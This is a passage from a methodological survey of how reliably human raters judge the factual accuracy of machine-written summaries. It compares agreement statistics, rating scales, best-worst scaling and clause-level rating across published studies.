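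Averaging did not improve agreement on misleading statements. These errors were rare. GPT-5.1, which Song and colleagues used as a judge model, found 35 of them in the same outputs, compared with 284 incorrect facts. But rarity probably doesn't fully explain the result. If the raters had shared a standard and differed only by chance, averaging should have brought their results closer together, unless the systems all misled readers about equally often. Song and colleagues attribute the result to the category being subjective. The judge models also applied different standards. In the weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 7 misleading statements and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 57.

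The "not checkable" row is more worrying for factuality research, because most definitions of hallucination include such unsupported statements. The raters agreed moderately on them in single texts, and their agreement was no better for whole systems. The raters may have had different ideas about how much a writer can reasonably infer from the data.

### Cut-offs

Researchers often interpret the coefficient using one of two sets of cut-offs. Under Krippendorff's, which are stricter, data are reliable at an alpha of at least 0.800, support tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and should be discarded below that. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the other set for kappa in 1977. It labels agreement slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that.

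The two standards can lead to opposite decisions. Landis and Koch would call the alphas in the financial study, from 0.479 to 0.595, moderate, but Krippendorff would discard the data. Song and colleagues describe their alpha of 0.578 for single texts as strong, a more favorable rating than either standard would give it.

Landis and Koch based their boundaries on personal judgement and gave no evidence for them. Joseph Fleiss, who devised Fleiss' kappa, set different boundaries, calling values above 0.75 excellent and values below 0.40 poor. Krippendorff's thresholds are also conventions, and he advised choosing the minimum acceptable value according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. Checking medical advice for dangerous errors should therefore require higher agreement than looking for a rough trend.

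A more basic objection is that equally accurate raters can show slight, moderate or substantial agreement by the Landis and Koch labels. Roger Bakeman and colleagues calculated in 1997 that two observers who are each right 85 percent of the time would have a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common categories, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten. They concluded that no single value of kappa is acceptable everywhere. With two categories and only 5 percent of claims unsupported, the same accuracy gives the kappa of 0.15 calculated earlier.

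### Low agreement limits tests of automatic scores

If the human ratings are mostly noise, even a perfect automatic score will correlate poorly with them. Averaging several raters helps. If the raters are equally reliable and make independent errors, the reliability of the average of m raters is roughly

m × α ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × α),

and the highest correlation that a score can be expected to reach is the square root of this. With three raters and an alpha of 0.50, the reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. With an alpha of 0.01, the ceiling is only 0.17.

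The encyclopedia study doesn't fit this pattern. Its judge model, Qwen3-32B, had a Spearman's rho of 0.59 with the average faithfulness rating, far above 0.17. Hussain and Nielbo take this as a sign that the average was still informative. If it was, the raters were probably not equally reliable. For example, one rater may have made most of the deductions, and the judge model may have marked down the same answers. A few large disagreements could also have lowered alpha much more than the rank correlation, because interval alpha squares the differences between ratings.

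Noise in the ratings lowers the correlations of all scores, so it could in principle explain ROUGE's poor record too, but it can't easily explain why one score does much better than another on the same ratings. In Koh's study of long government reports, for example, BARTScore tracked the consistency ratings and ROUGE didn't, so the ratings clearly contained information about accuracy that ROUGE missed.

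### What to report beside the coefficient

A low agreement coefficient can result from careless raters, vague instructions, a category that people understand differently, or texts that hardly differ. A few more statistics usually help distinguish these causes.

- **The distribution of the ratings.** With two raters and two categories, this takes four numbers, from which a reader can calculate kappa, AC1 and anything else. With a graded scale, it is the number of times each rater used each step.
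- **Raw agreement and the size of the differences.** Hüsünbeyi and colleagues give the average gap in points and the share of ratings within one and two points, which is how we know that their raters' disagreements about coherence were small.
- **Agreement on the rare category.** For unsupported claims, this is twice the number that both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags. In the three rows of the kappa table it is 0.90, 0.50 and 0, although raw agreement is 90 percent in each.
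- **A confidence interval.** The usual method is bootstrapping, which draws new samples of the same size from the rated items, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the coefficient each time. Skewed ratings make the interval much wider. By a standard formula, the kappa of 0.80 in the first row has a 95 percent interval of about 0.68 to 0.92, while the 0.44 in the second row could be anything from about 0.16 to 0.73.
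- **The level of the comparison.** A paper that uses ratings to find false claims should report agreement on claims, even if its agreement on systems is higher.

Measured agreement also depends on whether researchers calculate it before or after raters discuss their ratings. Zhou and colleagues had their raters discuss every claim that had received both a 1 and a 5, then used the agreed rating to test their automatic score. But they calculated alpha from the original ratings. Using the ratings from after the discussion would have raised alpha without showing that three new raters would agree any better. Even independent raters who agree can all be wrong, for instance if none of them knows enough about the subject to notice the error.

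## Rating scales against best-and-worst choices

Agreement between raters also depends on how researchers ask the question. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, compared four ways of asking crowdworkers whether an article supports its summary. They took 100 articles from each of two news collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and had four systems summarize every article: BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM. A job consisted of five articles with four summaries each and took about 20 minutes. Three workers did each job, using one of these methods:

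- rating each summary from 1 to 5, where the steps meant "very poor", "poor", "barely acceptable", "good" and "very good"
- rating each summary from 1 to 10
- choosing the most and the least consistent of the four summaries, which researchers call best-worst scaling
- making the same two choices, then rating the gap between them on a three-step scale

In best-worst scaling, a text's score is usually the share of times raters chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. The fourth method also gives more weight to choices with a wide gap.

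The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for single summaries and split-half reliability for the systems' average scores. (Tang and colleagues print both multiplied by 100.)

| Method | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.044 | 0.456 | 0.220 | 0.928 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.129 | 0.514 | 0.295 | 0.949 |
| Best and worst | 0.158 | 0.877 | 0.248 | 0.903 |
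| Best and worst, with gap | 0.293 | 0.925 | 0.306 | 0.930 |

Best-worst scaling with a gap had the highest alpha on both collections, but the higher of its two values, 0.306, is less than half of what Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions. With plain best-worst scaling, 75 percent of the CNN/DailyMail summaries had workers who did not all agree on whether the summary was best, worst or in between. Three workers choosing at random would have disagreed on 84 percent.

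### Stable rankings from unstable ratings

Split-half reliability estimates whether a second run of the study would give the systems similar scores. Researchers divide the ratings into two halves, average each system's ratings within each half, and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of averages. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) split the ratings so that the halves had no raters or articles in common, repeated the split 1,000 times, and averaged the results. Tang and colleagues largely followed their study design.

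Like other measures of agreement on system averages, this correlation can be high even when alpha is low, because each half averages about 150 ratings per system. It can also be high because one system is much better or worse than the rest. Suppose four systems average 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 2.8 in one half and 3.5, 3.4, 3.3 and 2.8 in the other. The correlation is 0.86, although the halves rank the top three systems in opposite orders.

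Something similar may have happened on XSum, where BERTSUM averaged 2.79 on the 5-point scale and the other three averaged between 3.29 and 3.43. The high split-half figures for XSum are good evidence that BERTSUM was the least consistent, but weaker evidence of how the others rank.

The workers did agree on the best system, ranking BART first on both collections with both rating scales and with plain best-worst scaling. PEGASUS had the highest ROUGE-1 score on both, by 0.12 points on CNN/DailyMail and 2.69 on XSum.

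Steen and Markert also found that researchers who want to rank systems on a fixed budget should collect one rating each for many summaries rather than several ratings for a few, and should use many raters. Three ratings for each of 100 summaries could come from three people or from 300, and if they come from only three, personal preferences can look like a real difference between systems. In their simulations, common significance tests that ignored which ratings came from the same person produced up to eight times as many false positives as they should have. Researchers still need several ratings per summary to measure agreement between raters or to find out whether one particular summary is accurate.

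### Why the 5-point scale failed on CNN/DailyMail

Most CNN/DailyMail summaries got a 4 or a 5. The systems' averages ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02, while each system's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1. An average of 150 such ratings would typically be off by about 0.08 by chance, which is half the gap between the best system and the worst. On XSum, the gap was 0.64 and the chance error about 0.11, so the same scale could separate the systems much better.

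Best-worst scaling worked on the same CNN/DailyMail summaries. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because workers who would have given two summaries a 5 had to look for a difference between them. Comparison also removes differences in leniency, since a worker who rates everything 5 and one who rates everything 3 can still choose the same best summary.

Steen and Markert got the opposite result when the ratings clustered near the top. They had crowdworkers judge CNN/DailyMail summaries for repetition, either by rating them from 1 to 7 or by ranking five summaries without ties. Most ratings were 7, which meant no repetition. The rating scale had a higher alpha than ranking (0.27 against 0.18) and a higher split-half reliability (0.95 against 0.91). Ranking did better for coherence, where the ratings were more spread out.

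This difference may arise because some of Tang's summaries rated 4 or 5 probably did differ in accuracy, and workers could see this when they compared them. Summaries with no repetition are equal on that measure, so ranking them for repetition is arbitrary. Newer systems make fewer factual errors, so four of their summaries will more often all be accurate, and making workers choose between them will tell us less.

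Workers may also break such ties by choosing the summary that reads better. If they all prefer smooth writing, their choices will look reliable without measuring accuracy. Tang and colleagues compared only the reliability of the four methods, not how well each identified errors an expert had found.

### How much work comparison saves

The case for best-worst scaling came largely from research on the emotional tone of words. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people judge how negative or positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were. With the same large number of answers, best-worst scaling had a split-half reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for a nine-step rating scale. Best-worst scaling needed only 30 percent as many answers to reach 0.95.

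Choosing the best and worst of four items is efficient because the two choices settle five of the six pairwise comparisons. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. Comparing every pair separately would take six questions.

But a best-worst question takes about 4.5 times as long to answer as putting an item into a category, according to an estimate cited in *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024). At that rate, collecting 30 percent as many answers would still take 1.35 times as long. The two figures come from different tasks, and the calculation probably doesn't apply to summaries, because raters spend much of their time reading the article whichever question they answer.

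### The same rater a week later

Raters are also inconsistent with themselves. Tang and colleagues asked 43 workers, without advance warning, to repeat a job one week after finishing it. On the 5-point scale, the two ratings of the same summary differed by 0.92 points on average.

That is a large change for this scale. Judging by the spread of the ratings, if the second rating had been unrelated to the first, the average difference would have been about 1.1 points on CNN/DailyMail and 1.5 on XSum. Tang and colleagues don't report the same figure for best-worst scaling, so the repeat test doesn't show that choices are more stable over time.

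Workers also used different parts of the scale. To measure this, Tang and colleagues divided the range two workers shared by the range they covered together. For example, if one worker's ratings run from 3 to 5 and another's from 2 to 5, the shared range is 2 points wide and the combined range is 3, which gives 0.67. On the 5-point scale, this ratio averaged 0.67 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.88 for XSum. Tang and colleagues think the wider range of quality on XSum led workers to use more of the scale.

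Researchers can correct for leniency with a calibration set, a group of texts that every rater scores. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used 1,000 translations on which earlier raters had agreed. If the earlier scores average 3.0 and a new rater's scores for the same translations average 3.2, the researchers subtract 0.2 from everything that rater scores. This makes averages from different raters more comparable, but it can't help when two raters disagree about which text contains the error.

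### The number of steps

A ten-point rating scale did better than a five-point one on all four of Tang's reliability figures. Other studies give little reason to think that adding points usually helps.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The items covered several tasks, including summaries and questions that test truthfulness. The reliability of the students' average score was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953. The formula for averaged raters implies a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student. In both cases, reliability was no higher on the longer scales.

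Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, compared scales for rating truthfulness. Crowdworkers searched the web for evidence and rated 180 statements by politicians on 3, 6 or 101 steps, with ten workers per statement on each scale. Agreement among workers (alpha) was between 0.066 and 0.131 on all three scales. On the 101-step scale, 22 percent of workers failed the quality checks, compared with 12 percent on the 3-step scale. Thirty-five percent of the scores on the 101-step scale were multiples of ten, evidently because many workers were treating it as a much shorter scale.

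A step is useful only if raters can tell it from the next one. Professional fact-checkers had sorted the American statements in Roitero's study into six levels, but the crowd's average ratings didn't differ significantly between any two neighbouring levels. When the researchers merged the six levels into two, the crowd's averages did differ significantly. (This was partly because each group was now three times as large.)

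Merging the steps of a rating scale doesn't always help, however. In the 2026 study *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, people rated replies to hateful false claims. Merging five steps into two raised their agreement on nearly every quality except the correction of factual errors.

A two-point scale is enough for some judgements. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used a yes-or-no question for whether a reply was reasonable, because raters in a pilot had struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. Whether a source supports a claim is often a yes-or-no question too. A graded scale makes more sense for a whole summary, which can be partly right.

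### A written meaning for each step

Tang's labels, from "very poor" to "very good", leave each worker to decide how bad an error is. One worker may give a summary with a wrong date a 4 because everything else is right, while another gives it a 2 because of the error.

Licht and colleagues tested a scale that defines each step and gives examples. Professional translators used it to compare the meaning of two texts:

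| Step | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The texts share few details and may be about different topics |
| 2 | Some important information differs or is missing, which changes the meaning |
| 3 | Only unimportant details differ |
| 4 | The texts mean the same but differ in style or emphasis |
| 5 | The texts are the same in both meaning and style |

One example of a score of 2 pairs "They flew out of the nest in groups" with "They flew into the nest together". By the same rule, "The drug increased deaths by 12 percent" would get a 2 if the reference had "reduced" instead of "increased", however many other words matched.

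On a four-step version of the defined scale, which merged steps 4 and 5, the average Fleiss' kappa was 0.55, compared with 0.43 for a five-step scale of general translation quality. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written definitions, because the question and the number of steps also differed. The defined scale had the higher kappa in only 7 of 12 combinations of language and direction, and for translations from Indonesian its kappa was 0.12, compared with 0.50 for the general scale.

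Definitions can also fail when they leave raters too much to interpret. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), raters had half an hour of training, then scored answers from 1 to 5 using a written rubric and a reference answer worth 5. Two raters gave the same score only 52.2 percent of the time and differed by more than two points in 17.1 percent of cases.

The rating scales in *FinGrAct* (2025) needed less interpretation. Three students judged explanations of why a claim was false, using short scales with strict rules, such as 0 to 2 for how many of the claim's errors the explanation pointed out. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.863. The researchers had also revised the instructions after a trial round, so the short scales weren't the only reason for this agreement.

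The instructions also need to cover omissions. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two sets of labels for the same 50 texts and got a kappa of 0.622 for factual accuracy. The disagreements were typically over whether an omission counted as a factual error. A summary that reports a drug's benefits but not its side effects may contain no false statement, so raters need to know whether to mark it down for accuracy or for completeness.

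### Truth apart from quality

Ratings of overall quality are a poor substitute for asking raters about accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of answers, summaries and product descriptions from 1 to 5. Another group checked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less.

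Giving accuracy its own question helps, but raters' overall opinion of a text can still affect their answers. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts independently of the prompt. Apparently, they judged the facts more harshly because they had already decided that the text was bad.

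Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, then themselves marked the errors in 300 of the texts. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. Separate questions can't prevent this if raters judge from the tone, so raters should also have to find evidence. In Roitero's study, for example, workers had to give a web address to support each rating.

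### When a claim can't be checked

Neither of Tang's rating scales had a "cannot tell" option. A worker who couldn't decide whether the article supported a summary had to pick a number, so a 3 could mean "partly wrong" or "not sure".

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), raters were to choose "cannot tell from evidence" if the evidence was irrelevant, too vague, cut off or conflicting, or if it covered only part of the claim. Cohen's kappa between the two raters ranged from 0.50 to 0.64 across the questions they answered.

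Raters agree more easily that evidence is insufficient than on why. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two raters gave the same main label to 94.4 percent of 250 scientific claims. But among the 215 claims where both found the evidence insufficient, they chose the same reason only 54.9 percent of the time. A single "cannot tell" option may therefore be enough, unless researchers need the reasons.

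Researchers also have to decide how to count such answers. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three raters searched for evidence, and a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" overrode "not enough information". This makes sense when one rater finds a page that the others missed, but it lets one rater's misreading decide the label. When two new raters checked 50 of the claims, both agreed with the original label on 94 percent. However, they received the passage behind the original verdict, so the check tested how people read the evidence, not whether they could find it.

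*VeriTrail* (2025) found that raters agreed less on claims they had said they were unsure about. Giving raters a separate box to mark when they are unsure would let researchers send those claims to an expert, rather than recording the doubt as a middling score.

### A ranking has no pass mark

Best-worst scaling can show which of four summaries is the most accurate, but not whether that summary is accurate enough to use. If all four include a made-up side effect, raters still have to choose one as the most consistent with the source.

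The scoring has the same limit because every set of four produces one "best" and one "worst", so the four systems' scores always average zero. If all four systems halve their errors, the average stays at zero, and adding a very bad system to the comparison can raise the others' scores. Tang's question about the gap doesn't solve this, because a small gap can separate two accurate summaries or two terrible ones.

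A rating scale at least lets workers rate every system as bad. On XSum, BART came first but averaged only 3.43 out of 5, between "barely acceptable" and "good". But such a score is hard to use as a pass mark, because a worker could rate a summary "good" even if it contained a false claim.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) studies how to make rankings of translation systems repeatable. It likewise doesn't try to measure any one system's absolute quality, and it warns that changes that make a ranking more stable could move it away from the true order. A ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a summarizer, but a hospital deciding whether to use either one needs to know how often its summaries contain a false claim. For that, raters have to judge each summary against a fixed standard rather than against other summaries.

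## Rating a whole summary against rating each clause

To give a long summary one score for accuracy, a rater has to check twenty or so statements against the source and then decide how much the false ones matter. Raters can also judge each statement separately and leave the score to arithmetic. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, compared the two methods on 120 summaries of about 200 words each. (Kalpesh Krishna also led the study in which a copied question outscored real systems on ROUGE-L.)

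Some of the summaries described science fiction stories and the rest biomedical papers. People wrote a third of them, and language models such as BART wrote the others. The models tended to copy from the biomedical papers, so for half of those summaries the team stopped the models from reusing any six words in a row.

Three freelancers scored each summary as a whole. The scores for the stories, from 1 to 100, came from *SQuALITY* (2022), which had collected the stories. For the biomedical papers, Krishna and colleagues hired new raters, who used a scale from 0 to 5.

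For the other method, the team split every sentence at its conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly produced clauses. Three freelancers from a different group then answered yes or no for each clause: does the source support it? A summary's score from one rater is

F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) ÷ n,

where n is the number of clauses, and each term in the brackets is 1 for a supported clause and 0 for an unsupported one. Take the summary "The trial enrolled 400 adults, and half of them took the drug. It reduced deaths by 12 percent, but it caused more bleeding." It has four clauses. If the source gives the reduction as 21 percent and supports everything else, the score is 3/4, or 75 points out of 100.

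### The spread between raters

Krishna and colleagues measured agreement by taking the standard deviation of the three raters' scores for each summary, converted to a 100-point scale, and averaging it over the summaries. A smaller figure means closer agreement.

| Summaries of | One score for the whole | Average of the clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
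| Biomedical papers, copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend clause ratings for long summaries and add that these ratings also show where the errors are.

But averaging many judgements narrows the spread even when the raters don't agree. Suppose three raters judge each clause of a 20-clause summary by tossing a coin. Over many such raters, the scores would have a standard deviation of 50/√20, or about 11 points. With only three raters, the measured standard deviation would average 8 or 10 points, depending on whether the formula divides by three or by two. That is close to the figure for the real clause ratings and smaller than all three figures for whole summaries, so by this measure raters who guessed at random would seem to agree better than raters who read the summary carefully and gave it one score.

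Matching scores can also hide disagreement over which clauses are wrong, as matching error counts can.

The raters agreed on single clauses much more often than chance would predict. All three gave the same answer for 82 percent of the clauses about stories and 74 percent of those about biomedical papers, compared with 25 percent for random answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the papers. Krishna and colleagues don't give a kappa for the whole-summary scores, so we can't tell from these figures which method produced better agreement.

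The two kinds of score may also cover different ranges. On the 100-point scale for correctness, the SQuALITY raters gave the two models' summaries average scores of 34.8 and 45.4, and the human-written summaries an average of 94.1. If a third of a summary's clauses are wrong, a rater who finds it useless might give it 35 points, but the formula gives it 67. If the formula pushes scores closer together, the raters' scores will differ by fewer points even if the raters disagree just as much about which summary is better.

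A second analysis avoids this problem because it uses Pearson correlation, which doesn't change when a scale shrinks or stretches. Krishna and colleagues correlated both sets of human scores with several automatic ones, then repeated the calculation many times with raters redrawn at random. On the biomedical papers, the 95 percent interval for the correlation was about 0.35 wide with whole-summary scores and 0.15 wide with clause scores, so the clause scores were steadier.

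Even a steady correlation can mislead, because ROUGE can separate human-written summaries from models' summaries without separating better model summaries from worse ones. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (2023) reanalysed the story data and found that ROUGE-1's correlation with the human scores fell from about 0.6 over all the summaries to −0.33 without the human-written ones. The human-written summaries had much higher ratings and shared more words with the references, which was enough to produce the high correlation. *SQuALITY* had reported a similar drop for ratings of overall quality, from 0.63 over all the summaries to −0.07 for the models' summaries alone.

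### The same physicians, both ways

Krishna and colleagues used different raters for the two methods, which could account for some of the difference. The people who scored whole summaries of biomedical papers included two with doctorates in the field. The clause raters had passed a test on planted errors and, unlike the others, saw highlighted passages in the source.

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, had the same physicians use both methods. They took 100 questions from patients and collected three answers to each, one by a physician, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 3.1. Six physicians worked in two groups of three, and each group rated 150 answers as wholes and sentence by sentence, in alternating batches. The sentence ratings covered up to six sentences from each answer.

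The table gives Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, regardless of how often raters use each category. Bologna and colleagues combined the sentence ratings in two ways, so there are two figures for each quality.

| Quality | Whole answer | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 |
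| Tells the patient about risks | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 |

Rating by sentence helped for correctness and hurt for relevance, probably because a physician can check "Isotretinoin is not an antibiotic" by itself, but whether a sentence is relevant depends on the sentences around it. Bologna and colleagues recommend choosing the method separately for each quality.

The gain on correctness may be smaller than it looks because the physicians accepted nearly every sentence. Randolph's kappa, like AC1, can then be high even if raters never object to the same sentence. For example, if two physicians using three categories each objected to a different 3 percent of sentences, their kappa would be 0.91.

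The choice of method also changed which answers scored highest. When raters scored whole answers for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, the physicians' answers averaged 0.78, behind GPT-4 at 0.92 and Llama at 0.93. When raters scored each sentence, the physicians' answers averaged 0.99, ahead of GPT-4 at 0.98 and Llama at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers marked the physicians down for being brief. Those raters may instead have noticed problems that no single sentence contains, such as a dose that doesn't fit the patient described in another sentence. Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that sentence ratings can miss such errors.

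Rating sentences instead of whole answers may not have made each physician more self-consistent, either. The physicians rated six answers again at the end of the study, which is too few to be sure. They gave the same correctness rating 97 percent of the time for whole answers and 86 percent for sentences.

### Raters who agree and miss the error

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) followed the advice to rate in small pieces. Three freelancers checked every sentence of 96 short-story summaries written by GPT and Claude models, and their agreement was very high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85). A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. By this rule, 35 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful.

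The researchers then checked the summaries in two other ways. In one, three researchers judged every summary and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. In the other, GPT-4 suggested possible errors, new freelancers decided which were real, and the researchers removed the false alarms. Combining the results of all three methods gave 60 unfaithful summaries, 25 of which the sentence raters had missed.

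Many of the missed errors were small. In one story, a man turns the heroine down and his husband insults her, but the summary has one man doing both. Such an error is easy to see once someone points it out, but three careful people can all miss it. When they do, they agree with one another, which raises kappa.

None of the methods found everything. The researchers' own judgements covered 43 of the 60 summaries. The freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions covered 50, but they also accepted suggested errors that weren't there. Subbiah and colleagues recommend sentence ratings when it is important to avoid false alarms, and a mix of methods and raters when the goal is to find as many errors as possible.

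The choice of raters can matter more than whether they rate whole summaries or single clauses. Subbiah and colleagues first tried workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who called 97 percent of the summaries faithful. In a test by Krishna and colleagues where half the clauses contained planted errors, Mechanical Turk workers were right 62 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, while freelancers with writing experience were right 90 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

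### Every clause counts the same

Krishna's formula gives all clauses equal weight. A 20-clause summary of a drug trial scores 95 whether its one error is the name of the hospital or a claim that the drug increased deaths when it reduced them. Averaging over clauses therefore has a milder form of ROUGE's problem. A false statement lowers the average, though it may not lower a ROUGE score, but each statement counts less as the text gets longer.

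Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o rewrite 6,733 of its answers so that the fact most important to the question was wrong and the rest stayed nearly the same. They then used a program instead of human raters to calculate the share of supported claims.

| Questions | Score | Original | Key fact wrong | Key fact removed |
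|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | All claims | 82.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 |
| One right answer | Vital claims only | 72.8 | 48.7 | 72.2 |
| Open-ended | All claims | 83.6 | 78.8 | 83.6 |
| Open-ended | Vital claims only | 82.7 | 75.4 | 82.9 |

If every claim counts equally, answering "nine" to "How many planets are in the solar system?" lowers the score only about as much as getting a few background details wrong. Counting only the claims that GPT-4o labelled vital made a large difference for questions with one right answer, but little difference for open-ended questions, where the model labelled more than a third of the claims vital.

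Wanner and colleagues also tried failing any answer with even one unsupported vital claim. For questions with one right answer, this rule caught 90 percent of the falsified answers, but it also failed 45 percent of the originals.

Removing the key fact barely changed any of these scores, because they measure the share of claims in the text that are supported, and a missing claim isn't counted. To catch omissions, someone has to list in advance what the text should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a list of relevant facts for each question, weights them by importance, and scores how much of the list an answer covers.

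Weights are easy to add to the formula. If each clause has a weight w, the score becomes the total weight of the supported clauses divided by the total weight of all clauses. Suppose the clause about deaths has a weight of 10 and the other 19 clauses have a weight of 1 each. If only the clause about deaths is wrong, the summary scores 19/29, or about 66%. If only the hospital is wrong, it scores 28/29, or about 97%.

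Deciding where the weights should come from is harder. Krishna and colleagues suggest that in medicine the weights could favour clauses about the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. They doubt that one standard of importance would work across subjects, and point out that importance also depends on the reader. Wanner and colleagues leave the question open too.

Even without weights, researchers who have clause ratings can report the share of summaries with no errors as well as the average score. If every clause has an independent 5 percent chance of being false, 20-clause summaries will average 95 points, but only 36 percent (0.95²⁰) will be free of errors.

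### Judging only some of the clauses

Rating each clause takes longer than rating a whole summary. In one of Krishna's experiments, raters took a median of about 41 seconds per clause, or about 14 minutes for 20 clauses. The instructions for rating whole summaries suggested 15 minutes to read the source and 5 minutes for each summary. Bologna's physicians spent an average of 460 seconds on an answer when they rated its sentences, compared with 239 seconds when they rated it as a whole.

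Krishna and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if each rater judged only a random part of each summary. They did this by sampling from the ratings they already had. When they sampled half the clauses, Kendall's tau between the partial and full scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.89.

Part of that correlation is automatic, because the full set includes the half it is compared with. Even if every judgement were random, tau would be about 0.50. The real figures are well above this, so rating half the clauses gives a good idea of how the full ratings would rank the summaries.

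Rating only half the clauses increased the spread between raters by 30 to 40 percent. This is roughly the expected increase, since halving the number of judgements in an average raises its standard deviation by 41 percent if the errors are independent. On the biomedical papers, scores based on 30 percent of the clauses or fewer varied more than scores for whole summaries.

Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences per answer gave a rank correlation above 0.8 with rating all six, and took about as long as rating the answer as a whole. Random judgements would reach about 0.7 in this comparison, so the result is weaker support for rating only some of the sentences than Krishna's.

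Sampling also works less well as models improve. If a long summary from a recent model contains only one false clause, a rater who judges a random half of the clauses saves time but has an even chance of missing the error. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial ratings may not suit summaries with very few errors, but they noted in 2023 that the systems they studied made plenty.

### Highlighting the source didn't help

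Raters spend much of their time searching the source, so several earlier studies had suggested highlighting the passages most relevant to each statement. Krishna and colleagues first looked for a program that could do this. They marked the best supporting sentences by hand for 125 clauses about the stories. The best program, SuperPAL, had the right sentence among its top three suggestions 61 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for matching by ROUGE-1.

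They then planted errors in 50 clauses from human-written summaries by swapping names or adding negations, and mixed them with 50 unaltered clauses. Raters judged the clauses without highlights, with SuperPAL's highlights, or with passages the researchers had picked.

| Highlights | Correct | Fleiss' kappa | Seconds per clause | Seconds, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
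| Chosen by SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Highlights helped raters judge the first few clauses faster, but they didn't improve accuracy, even when people had chosen the highlights. Krishna and colleagues think the speed advantage faded because raters soon got to know the story. The test may also have been too easy to show a gain in accuracy, since raters got 93 percent right without highlights.

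Five raters who had used highlights on the models' summaries found them useful when a clause was correct and close to the source's wording. When a clause was false, there was often no supporting passage to highlight, and the raters had to search the document before they could be sure. Nearly all said they needed to read the whole source first, and they relied heavily on keyword searches. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling raters to do the same, because judging from the highlights alone could bias them.

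### What researchers do in practice

Most papers on long summaries from 2018 to 2022 used neither method. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from those years that tested systems on summaries averaging at least 150 words, and 73 percent had no human ratings of long summaries. That includes 62 percent with no human ratings at all and 11 percent in which people rated only short summaries from other collections. Twenty of the papers said such ratings are expensive, slow or difficult.

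Of the 44 papers that had people rate long summaries, 37 collected judgements of whole summaries and only 6 collected judgements of smaller pieces. Thirty-three had several raters per summary, but just 12 reported how well the raters agreed.

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined more recent work and a wider range of tasks, including dialogue, question answering and story writing. They read 284 papers in which people evaluated long generated text, all from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. They checked each paper for 20 details that a reader would need to repeat or interpret the evaluation, and gave credit for any mention of a detail.

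| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| What quality the raters judged | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How the researchers settled disagreements | 31% |
| Steps to ensure good ratings, such as training | 22% |
| Standard errors or confidence intervals | 10% |
| A power analysis | 0% |

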